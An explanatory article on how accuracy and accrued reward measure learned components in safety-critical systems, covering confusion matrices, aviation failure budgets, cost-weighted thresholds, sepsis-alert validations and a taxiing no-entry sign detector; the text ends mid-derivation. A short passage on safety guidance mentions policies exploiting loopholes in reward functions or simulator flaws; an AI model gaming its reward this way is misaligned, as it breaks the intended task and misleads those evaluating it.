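# Accuracy and Accrued Reward as Performance Metrics in Safety-Critical Machine Learning

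## What accuracy, accrued reward and safety requirements each measure

Machine learning builds software by fitting a model to data instead of having someone write out the rules. Engineers now put learned components into cars, aircraft, medical devices and factory robots. Many of these are safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Whoever decides whether a learned component is good enough to put into service usually starts from one number. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as a pedestrian detector, that number is accuracy, the share of test cases the model gets right. For a controller that learns by trial and error, it is accrued reward, the total points the controller collects in a run, averaged over many runs.

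Safety engineers list the harms a system could cause and use them to set a limit on how often each part may fail. Accuracy and accrued reward are not derived this way, so a high score on either does not show that the system is safe enough to use.

### Accuracy and the four outcomes of a yes/no test

In supervised learning, each training input is labelled with the output that the model should give. An image of a road crossing, for example, is labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", usually by a person. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's outputs fit the labels closely.

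A close fit to the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, because it may have learned quirks of the training data. Developers therefore test the finished model on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to gather evidence that learned components are safe, calls for the final test data to be produced independently of the training data. It also allows testers to add cases chosen to probe a particular requirement.

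A yes/no classifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose a pedestrian detector runs on 1,000 held-out images, 100 of which contain a pedestrian:

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs "pedestrian" | 90 true positives | 20 false positives |
| Model outputs "no pedestrian" | 10 false negatives | 880 true negatives |

All the common measures come from this table, which engineers call a confusion matrix.

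- **Accuracy** is the share of all cases with a correct output: (90 + 880) / 1,000, or 97%.
- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of real positives that the model detects: 90 / 100, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate.
- **Specificity** is the share of real negatives that the model correctly leaves alone: 880 / 900, or about 98%.
- **Precision** is the share of the model's positive outputs that are correct: 90 / 110, or about 82%.
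- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that are really positive: 100 / 1,000, or 10%. It describes the test images and would be the same for any model.

Accuracy counts the ten missed pedestrians and the twenty false alarms equally, as thirty errors, even though these are plainly different events on a road.

### Accrued reward

Reinforcement learning uses a reward function instead of labels. After a controller acts and its surroundings change, this formula assigns a number to what just happened. The state is the situation at a given moment, and the action is what the controller does next. The controller's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one delivery trip.

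Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard definitions. An episode leaves a record of states and actions, called a trajectory:

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, s_T)$$

The reward function $R$ takes a state, the action and the state that followed, and returns a number. Accrued reward is the sum of those numbers over the episode:

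$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

(Many versions discount later rewards, so that they count for less.) The same policy will accrue different totals in different episodes, because starting points vary and the world is not fully predictable. The score of the policy $\pi$ is therefore the expected value of the total:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[G(\tau)]$$

Testers cannot observe $J$ directly, so they run many episodes and use the mean of $G$ as an unbiased estimate. The same construction appears in control engineering, which minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, and in utility theory, where it is called expected utility.

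A delivery robot's reward function might give 10 points for handing over the parcel and subtract 0.1 for every step. A successful delivery then accrues 6 if it takes 40 steps and 4 if it takes 60, while a trip that ends undelivered after 100 steps accrues −10. If 100 test episodes contain 50, 40 and 10 of these trips respectively, the estimate of $J$ is their average, 3.6, although no single trip accrued that total.

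Training optimizes only $J$. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts an established hazard-analysis method to reinforcement learning, points out that the reward function implicitly defines every objective, including safety. The delivery robot's reward formula has no term for knocking into a passer-by, so a 40-step trip that knocks someone over still accrues a reward of 6.

### Where a safety requirement comes from

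*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by a US expert committee, adapts its definitions of safety terms from an international standard. Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, and it changes over time. The Wright brothers accepted far more risk than an airline passenger does today. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, so a safe system can still carry some risk.

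To get from there to a requirement, engineers first identify hazards and work out what each could lead to. They then judge how severe the consequences are, and severity fixes how often the event may happen. Civil aviation has the most explicit scale. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on transport aircraft, matches each class of severity to an allowable average probability per flight hour:

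| Severity | Typical effect | Allowable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people outside the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

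A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one such event in a billion flight hours. Meeting that figure is not enough, because the FAA treats these figures as guidelines and also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic outcome.

The last step divides the allowance among components. Engineers trace which combinations of component failures would produce the event, often in a diagram called a fault tree, and give each component a share of the permitted probability. A learned model has to stay within its share. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies this process to a neural network that spots no-entry signs for taxiing aircraft. Aviation engineers had applied numerical budgets only to hardware and had relied on rigorous development processes for software, and Pai found no existing guidance for turning such a budget into a valid performance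 requirement for a learned model.

An operational goal, by contrast, comes from what the people who deploy the system want it to do, such as deliver parcels, get passengers to their destinations on time or move data quickly. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) formally separates operational goals from safety requirements, using a mission reward that designers define and a safety reward that comes from the safety analysis. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the two conflict. A drone meets its operational goal of high data throughput by flying too close to obstacles, which breaks its safety requirement.

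According to the same textbook, adding the safety requirement to the reward function as another penalty often fails, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, may be unacceptable even during training, or may not translate into a smooth penalty. Some methods keep a separate running total of violations, called a constraint cost. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adds that a learned policy is so closely tied to the behaviour of the whole system that its safety requirements overlap with the system's own. A pedestrian detector can have a narrow requirement about missed pedestrians, whereas a driving policy's requirement is close to "drive safely", which someone then has to express as a formula.

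### One form, three choices

Accuracy and accrued reward look unrelated, but they are built the same way. Pai writes a model's probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs, in which each input contributes its frequency multiplied by 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Turn the scores round, so that $c(x)$ is 1 for a correct output, and the sum is the accuracy that the model would have in long use:

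$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{x} \Pr(x)\, c(x)$$

A test set estimates this by counting. The expected accrued reward of a policy has the same structure, with whole episodes in the place of single inputs:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau \mid \pi)\, G(\tau)$$

Each is an average of per-case scores, so whoever sets it up has to choose what to score, how to weight the scores, and which cases to sample.

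Choosing what to score leaves the most room for omission. Accuracy usually compares one output with one label. It does not measure whether a detector found a pedestrian early enough for the car to brake unless someone adds that to the score. For accrued reward, designers choose what to score when they select the terms of the reward function, such as time, distance, fuel and collisions.

Accuracy gives every error a weight of one, which is easy to overlook because the weights aren't written out. In a reward function, the weights are explicit coefficients. In the delivery example, they make a successful handover worth exactly 100 steps of delay, whether or not anyone intended that trade-off.

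The choice of test cases can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. If half the test images contained a pedestrian, the accuracy of the pedestrian detector above would fall from 97% to about 94%, with the same recall and specificity. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions also help determine which situations it meets, a dependence shown by the $\pi$ after the bar in the second formula. Two policies tested from the same starting points can therefore face different cases.

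The aviation targets are also averages, since each limits the average probability of an event per flight hour. The hazard analysis defines the event, and the event's severity determines the limit. For accuracy, a benchmark's designers make the corresponding choices, often without a particular aircraft or car in mind.

### Why engineers still use single numbers

Accuracy and accrued reward are used partly because they are easy to compute. Once the test set is labelled, accuracy takes one pass through it and a division. Accrued reward takes even less extra work, since the training process computes it anyway.

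A single number also makes comparison possible. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet scored so far above earlier methods on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, that the field turned towards deep learning. The size of the improvement was obvious because the methods shared a test set and a score. Within a project, a score for each policy produces a ranking, which separate findings about each one would not. As Knox and colleagues explain, the score also determines which policies count as the best possible.

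The strongest reason for using accuracy and accrued reward is that optimisation needs a quantity to improve. Many reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between estimating $J$ for the current policy and changing the policy to raise it. Supervised training usually minimises a related measure of error, the loss function, and developers then use accuracy to choose between the trained models. Accuracy also helps designers plan data collection. The National Academies committee describes how designers plot accuracy against the amount of training data, set a target, and estimate how much more data they need.

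These metrics are useful only if they measure the right thing. Knox and colleagues note that changing the definition of a metric typically changes how policies rank, and that even a perfect optimiser is limited by the metric it optimises. Ashmore and colleagues complain that people over-report simple scores because they are easy to produce, and don't explain how those scores relate to the conditions in which the system will operate.

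### How safety guidance treats the two kinds of learning

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) is guidance for any industry, published by a professional network of safety engineers, researchers and regulators. Its objective COM2-3 is that developers should measure an algorithm's performance objectively. Under this objective, the designers of the whole system set the required level of performance, and the method of measurement should relate directly to the requirements they pass down.

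For classifiers, the guidance names precision, recall and accuracy, measured on withheld data. It describes these as statistical rather than absolute measures of correctness and lists ways they can mislead. Models with good scores can still fail on adversarial inputs, which differ only minutely from examples the models handle correctly. If one class dominates the data, performance on that class can dominate the score. A model may also have learned a shortcut that relies on a feature of the training data that will be missing in real use. For that reason, the working group recommends an entirely independent data set for at least part of the testing, despite the cost.

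The working group discusses reinforcement learning in a single paragraph under the same objective. The reward function embodies the desired performance, and the task is to write one without loopholes, particularly when the policy is trained in a simulator whose flaws it could exploit. The working group suggests evaluating the policy in a second simulator, analogous to a held-out test set, but concedes that building and maintaining one is likely to be expensive.

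The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a second simulator would expose a policy that had learned to exploit errors in the first, but not a mistake in a reward function that both simulators used. People can recheck a classifier's labels by looking at the images, whereas a policy's accrued reward is calculated using the reward function that may be wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also uses ground truth to assess supervised models and rewards to assess policies, but it draws on earlier guidance from the same working group, so it is not independent support. The working group says that its objectives rest more on theory than on practice and that it does not yet regard them as proven through use.

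### Average-case and worst-case performance

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, said at a webinar on its report that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, above all where a person could be hit (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

The National Academies report uses two figures to illustrate the gap between machine learning performance and safety requirements. The best image classifier it cites reaches 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The report describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, but the more serious problem with the comparison is that the figures have different units. The accuracy figure is per photograph, whereas targets like 10⁻⁹ usually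 apply to a dangerous failure of a whole system over an hour of operation. A classifier that receives ten images a second from a camera has 36,000 chances an hour to be wrong, and most of those errors would hurt nobody. The size of the gap therefore can't be calculated by subtracting one figure from the other. The figures still support the committee's practical conclusion that better learning alone will not close the gap and that designers need other safeguards, such as radar alongside cameras, to catch the model's mistakes.

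The committee's argument about training is stronger because it does not depend on how good the current models are. Learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over the whole training set, so training will favour a model that does slightly better in common situations and much worse in rare ones if its average error is lower. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of images from ten kinds of scene. A detector with 99% accuracy in nine of them and 79% in the tenth, say rain at night, has an overall accuracy of 97%, which does not show that the detector is worse in the rain.

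The National Academies committee prefers to divide the intended operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, set an error target for each according to the harm at stake, and collect training and test data to match. "Worst case" then means the worst scenario in the catalogue. This can reveal a failure confined to one scenario, such as a rainy night, but the score within each scenario is still an average and doesn't guarantee performance on every input. The committee says that researchers have yet to develop learning algorithms for this approach, and it concludes that generalised performance metrics are not generally sufficient for evaluating safety. A catalogue also covers only the scenarios its compilers thought of, and the committee stresses that a vehicle on public roads will eventually meet one they did not list.

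## How accuracy counts errors when dangers are rare and costs unequal

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so missing rare dangers, such as a cracked bearing or a child in the road, barely lowers it. A system that never warns anyone can therefore score higher than one that finds nearly every fault.

### Recall, specificity and prevalence

Positives make up a share $p$ of all cases (the prevalence), and the model gets a fraction of them right equal to its recall. Negatives make up the remaining $1-p$, and the model gets a fraction of those right equal to its specificity. Adding the two contributions gives the accuracy:

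$$\text{accuracy} = \text{recall} \times p + \text{specificity} \times (1-p)$$

When positives are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. If one case in 1,000 is positive, raising recall from 0% to 100% adds only 0.1 percentage points to accuracy, and a drop in specificity of about the same size cancels the gain. A program that answers "no" to everything has an accuracy of $1-p$, where $p$ is the fraction of cases that are positive, or 99.9% in this example.

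Compared with a program that never raises an alarm, a detector gets one more answer right for each true alarm and one more wrong for each false alarm. It is therefore more accurate only if more than half of its alarms are true, meaning its precision is above 50%. Detectors of rare events often have much lower precision.

Researchers have long known about the problem. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) cites a survey of 517 papers on rare-class problems, 201 of which used accuracy even though the researchers knew that the classes were unbalanced. Brabec and Machlica also found several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always guessing the common class. Accuracy was just as common in general benchmarks. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner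 and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,298 benchmark datasets and found that accuracy was used for 38% of them. For 83% of those, researchers reported no other metric.

### A less accurate detector that costs less

Suppose a fault detector with 95% recall and 95% specificity examines 100,000 cases, 100 of which are real faults. The alternative is a system that always outputs "no fault".

| | Always "no fault" | Detector |
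|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 0 | 95 |
| Faults missed | 100 | 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4,995 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 95% |
| Precision | Undefined | About 1.9% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 false alarms | 10,000 | 5,495 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 false alarms | 1,000 | 5,045 |

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the less accurate detector roughly halves the total cost. At a ratio of 10 it is about five times as expensive as doing nothing. To find where the order reverses, let a miss cost $k$ false alarms and set the two totals equal:

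$$100k = 5k + 4{,}995 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 53$$

The confusion matrix does not contain $k$, which has to come from the hazard analysis and can be hard to determine. A false alarm in a factory might take ten minutes of a technician's time, while a missed fault might destroy a machine or sever a worker's hand. The calculation also weights every false alarm equally, which is doubtful when there are 4,995 of them. Operators who have checked hundreds of false alarms may stop checking, which would make the 95 real ones much less useful.

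### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Many classifiers output a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". Lowering the threshold finds more of the real positives but also raises more false alarms. One trained model can therefore serve as many different detectors, and choosing between them means deciding how harmful a missed positive is compared with a false alarm.

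The best threshold is easy to derive if the scores are calibrated probabilities. Calibrated means that among all the cases to which the model assigns 20%, about 20% really are positive. Let $q$ be the probability for the case at hand. An alarm will be false with probability $1-q$, and silence will be a miss with probability $q$. The alarm has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-q)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} < q\,C_{\text{miss}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}} = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

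If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the system should warn whenever the probability of a fault is above about 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which also maximises accuracy. A detector tuned for accuracy therefore warns only when a fault is more likely than not, even if a miss is bad enough to justify warning at 1%. The same rule explains the break-even point of 53. Each of the detector's alarms has a 1.87% chance of being real, so acting on one is worthwhile only if $1/(1+k)$ is below 1.87%.

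The probability $q$ depends on the prevalence of faults. When only one case in 1,000 is a fault, the sensor readings have to be about 10 times as likely under a fault as under normal operation to raise $q$ to 1%, and 999 times as likely to raise it to 50%. Statisticians call this multiple the likelihood ratio, and few sensors provide one as high as 999.

The derivation assumes that correct answers cost nothing and that the probabilities are calibrated, which developers need to check separately. Blagec and colleagues describe proper scoring rules, which help with this check. One such rule, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. These scores assess only the prediction, so whoever knows the costs can choose the threshold. They can also look good simply because events are rare. In the example, a model that assigns every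 case a 0.1% chance of being a fault would have a Brier score of about 0.001, close to the ideal of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish between cases.

Some developers keep the threshold fixed and rebalance the training data with synthetic examples of the rare class. Gittlin (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, compared the two approaches on two financial datasets and found that moving the threshold usually worked better. Positives made up more than a fifth of each dataset, so the results are weak evidence about faults that occur once in 1,000 cases.

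### When plain accuracy is the right measure

Rarity alone does not make accuracy misleading. If both kinds of error cost the same, total cost is proportional to the number of errors, so the most accurate system has the lowest total cost at any prevalence. In the example, if every error cost 1, the silent system would cost 100 and the detector 5,000, so accuracy would rank them correctly.

Accuracy is the right measure when every error does about the same harm and the test cases have the same mix as the cases in use. A camera that reads serial numbers for a stock list comes close if each misread number requires one manual lookup, whichever digit was wrong. Balancing the numbers of faulty and healthy cases does not help when some errors do more harm than others, because accuracy still gives a missed fault the same weight as a false alarm.

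### What four common alternatives leave out

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for accuracy, of which four are especially common. In the formulas, TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

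Under balanced accuracy, a system that never raises an alarm scores only 50%, however rare the faults are. But the score doesn't depend on prevalence, so a system can score 95% even when 98% of its alarms are false. Balanced accuracy also implies a cost ratio that nobody chose. With 999 healthy cases for every fault, one missed fault lowers the score as much as 999 false alarms do, which is ten times the ratio assumed in the example.

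The F1 score combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 ignores true negatives. If the detector correctly passed another million healthy cases, F1 would not change, although the false-alarm rate would be far lower. F1 also weights precision and recall equally. Users can change the weighting with a version called F-beta, but Blagec and colleagues found a weighting other than the default only once in their collection.

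The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. It is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the model's outputs, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no association:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Some researchers consider it the most informative single number for unbalanced data. It still has no place for the cost of a miss.

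The last of the four avoids choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{+} = s_{-})$$

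AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, whatever the prevalence, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. It averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Brabec and Machlica give the example of detecting intrusions on a computer network, where false alarms are so expensive that only false-alarm rates below one in 10,000 are practical. There, 99.99% of the area comes from false-alarm rates too high to be practical, and the model with the larger AUC can be worse at every usable threshold.

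| | Always "no fault" | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 95% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| MCC | Undefined, usually set to 0 | 0.13 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The same detector scores very well on two of these measures and very badly on the other two. It scores better than the silent system on all four, no matter how harmful a miss is. But if a miss does less harm than 53 false alarms, the silent system is better.

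Precision, and F1 with it, also depends on how testers put the test set together. They often keep every rare case and only a sample of the common ones. With 100 faults and 100 healthy cases, the detector would raise 95 true alarms and 5 false ones, for a precision of 95% instead of 1.9%. Brabec and Machlica recommend recalculating precision for the real prevalence, which takes only recall and specificity:

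$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times p}{\text{recall} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

The same correction applies if prevalence changes after deployment, provided that recall and specificity stay as they were.

### Metrics that favour missing a very rare class

F1 and MCC became popular largely because they were meant to correct accuracy's weakness on rare classes. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, show that they fail to do so when the class is rare enough. Earlier comparisons mostly computed different metrics from finished confusion matrices, whereas Holzmann and Klar examine which classifier results from tuning the threshold to maximise each metric.

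They prove that the best classifier under any such metric raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds some cutoff, derive an equation for that cutoff, and solve it for a textbook case where both classes' scores follow bell curves of the same width. As prevalence falls towards zero, the best cutoffs for F1 and Cohen's kappa, a related measure of agreement, grow without limit, so recall falls towards zero. The best cutoff for MCC levels off, but at a value that can be very large.

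When positives are very rare, false alarms dominate the denominator of F1, so F1 is roughly proportional to recall divided by the false-alarm rate. In the bell-curve case, this ratio keeps rising as the threshold gets stricter, so the detector with the highest F1 hardly ever raises an alarm.

In a simulation with 100,000 cases, Holzmann and Klar lowered the share of positives from 30% to 1% and chose the threshold with the best Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) each time. Recall fell from 77% to 32%. With heavily overlapping classes and a prevalence of 0.1%, recall at the threshold with the best F1 is 3%.

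Low recall can be the right result. If the classes overlap that much and a miss is as harmful as 100 false alarms, the threshold that minimizes total harm also finds only about 4% of the positives, because finding more would cause too many false alarms. The objection to F1 is that the weight it implies for a miss relative to a false alarm changes with the data, even when the harm from each error stays the same. At a prevalence of 0.1%, Holzmann and Klar's cutoffs imply that a miss is as bad as about 99 false alarms when the bell curves are one standard deviation apart, but only about 4 when they are three apart.

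At three standard deviations, their formulas give the following results for 100,000 cases with 100 faults:

| | Best threshold for F1 | Least-cost threshold, miss = 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 36 | 77 |
| False alarms | About 40 | About 1,170 |
| Total cost | About 6,400 | About 3,500 |

A team that tuned this detector for F1 would miss nearly two-thirds of the faults and pay almost twice as much as necessary.

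Holzmann and Klar propose modified versions of these metrics with an extra parameter that caps the cutoff. In the simulation with 1% positives, one setting of the modified MCC raised recall from 32% to 70% and lowered specificity from 99.4% to 92.9%, which means roughly 390 more positives found and 6,400 more false alarms. Whether this is an improvement again depends on the cost ratio, and the parameter has no direct interpretation as a cost.

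It is simpler to put the cost ratio into the score. Medical researchers do so with net benefit, which for $n$ cases is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{1}{k} \times \frac{FP}{n}$$

With $k = 100$, the fault detector has a net benefit of 45 per 100,000 cases, the same as finding 45 faults with no false alarms. The silent system has a net benefit of zero. When people disagree about the costs, analysts can plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of ratios.

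### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that causes organs to begin failing, and patients do better with early treatment. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic hospital records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Few researchers outside the company had tested it when Wong, Otles and colleagues compared its scores with what later happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

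They covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63, well below the figures that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model sent alerts for 18% of all stays but still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (33% recall), and its precision was 12%. Its accuracy was about 80%, whereas never sending an alert would have been 93% accurate.

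By the cost calculation, even this model would be better than no alerts if missing a case of sepsis were more than about seven times as bad as a false alert. But doctors and nurses would still look for sepsis without the model. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. That is one for every 38 stays with an alert, and it measures what the model added much better than recall does.

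According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic replied that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. That is true, but a higher threshold would have pushed recall below 33%, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The two sides also disagreed about how to define sepsis. The researchers did not consider Epic's own analysis wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but they regarded its billing-code definition as imprecise and of little clinical use.

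Results elsewhere were also poor. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the first version in two county emergency departments and found a recall of 14.7% and a precision of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours. The model's accuracy was 93.3%, but a model that never alerted would have scored 97.4%. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a later review of 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic pointed out that most of those tests used first-generation models.

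Part of the trouble was that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% once the test excluded data recorded after staff ordered a blood culture. A model can score well this way by flagging patients whose infections doctors already suspect. The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

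### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis prediction model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set the model's threshold at each site so that it found 60% of sepsis cases.

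| Health system | Sepsis prevalence | AUC | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site, and precision roughly doubled. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common there. Precision was below 50% at all four sites, so never alerting would still have been more accurate. The threshold needed for 60% recall ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

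These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The analysis left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients became septic within the first hour, before they had the blood count the model needs for a reliable score. The alerts were also live, and an alert can lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model's introduction, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

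Much depends on what counts as a case. A patient in hospital for three days receives nearly 300 scores. An evaluation can ask whether the model ever gave a warning during the stay, or whether each separate score was right about the next few hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area:

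| Unit of analysis | AUC | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Each prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

For patients with sepsis, the whole-stay method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discarded earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis mostly had short stays, which left less time for false alerts. Both of these raise the AUC. Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUC fell to 0.53, barely above chance, because an early false alert could mute a later correct one.

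The drop is sometimes smaller. Tuttle and colleagues used the model without local training. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits at another Boston-area hospital group and found an AUC of 0.89 per visit and 0.84 per prediction. Local training may explain much of the difference, though the two teams' methods also differed. At one threshold, the copy found 82% of sepsis cases with a precision of 11%, so staff would have to assess about nine patients for each real case.

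Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, but a hospital that compared only AUCs would not see that the highest came from the rarest definition, which 1.2% of visits met, or that the model's precision was higher under the definition it had been trained on.

Epic's separate sepsis model for children shows that a high percentage can mean little when a condition is very rare. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that researchers tested the model on 166,943 emergency visits in New York, of which 189 involved sepsis. Recall was 36% and precision 3%. The article adds that clinicians can be nearly certain that a child without an alert is not septic, because 99% of such children were not, but they could be as certain without the model, since about 99.9% of all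 the children in the study did not have sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis from the model's.

Sepsis alerts with poor precision may still be useful. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) argues that hospitals should judge an alert by whether patients get the right treatment sooner, without too many alerts or unnecessary treatment. The letter cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies that found a 19% lower risk of death where alert systems were in use. Those studies covered many different systems, so they don't show that Epic's works, and Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to measure whether the new version saves lives.

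## From a safety target to a required error rate: an aircraft braking example

A cost ratio helps a team choose between two detectors, but an aircraft manufacturer also needs a maximum error rate for the chosen detector. To derive that rate from a safety target, engineers need a model of how errors on single images combine to make the whole system fail.

Pai derived a required error rate from a safety target for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The requirement is surprisingly lenient because a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can meet a limit of two failures in 10,000. This result assumes that the misses are independent of each other, which Pai concedes they are not.

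### The limit on missed signs

No-entry signs keep taxiing aircraft out of places such as one-way taxiways and roads. In Pai's example, a neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a sign. Rule-based software then alerts the crew if the network detects one in enough images. The full system can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the alert.

Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup for when they are distracted. A lost or faulty alert therefore counts as a minor failure, with an allowance of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai takes this rating from a 2024 case study of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues, whose fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft is assumed to meet two such signs per flight on average, so the allowance per taxi operation is half that figure, or 2 × 10⁻⁴.

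### Twelve images and a vote

The system has very little time to detect a sign. Pai gives a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (about 15 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared, and a maximum required detection distance of 85 metres. At top speed, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system bases its decision on 12 images, so it would need about ten a second.

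The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. Seven misses therefore cause a failure. Let $p$ be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If $p$ is the same for every image and each miss is independent of the others, the number of misses $M$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \Pr(M \ge 7) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

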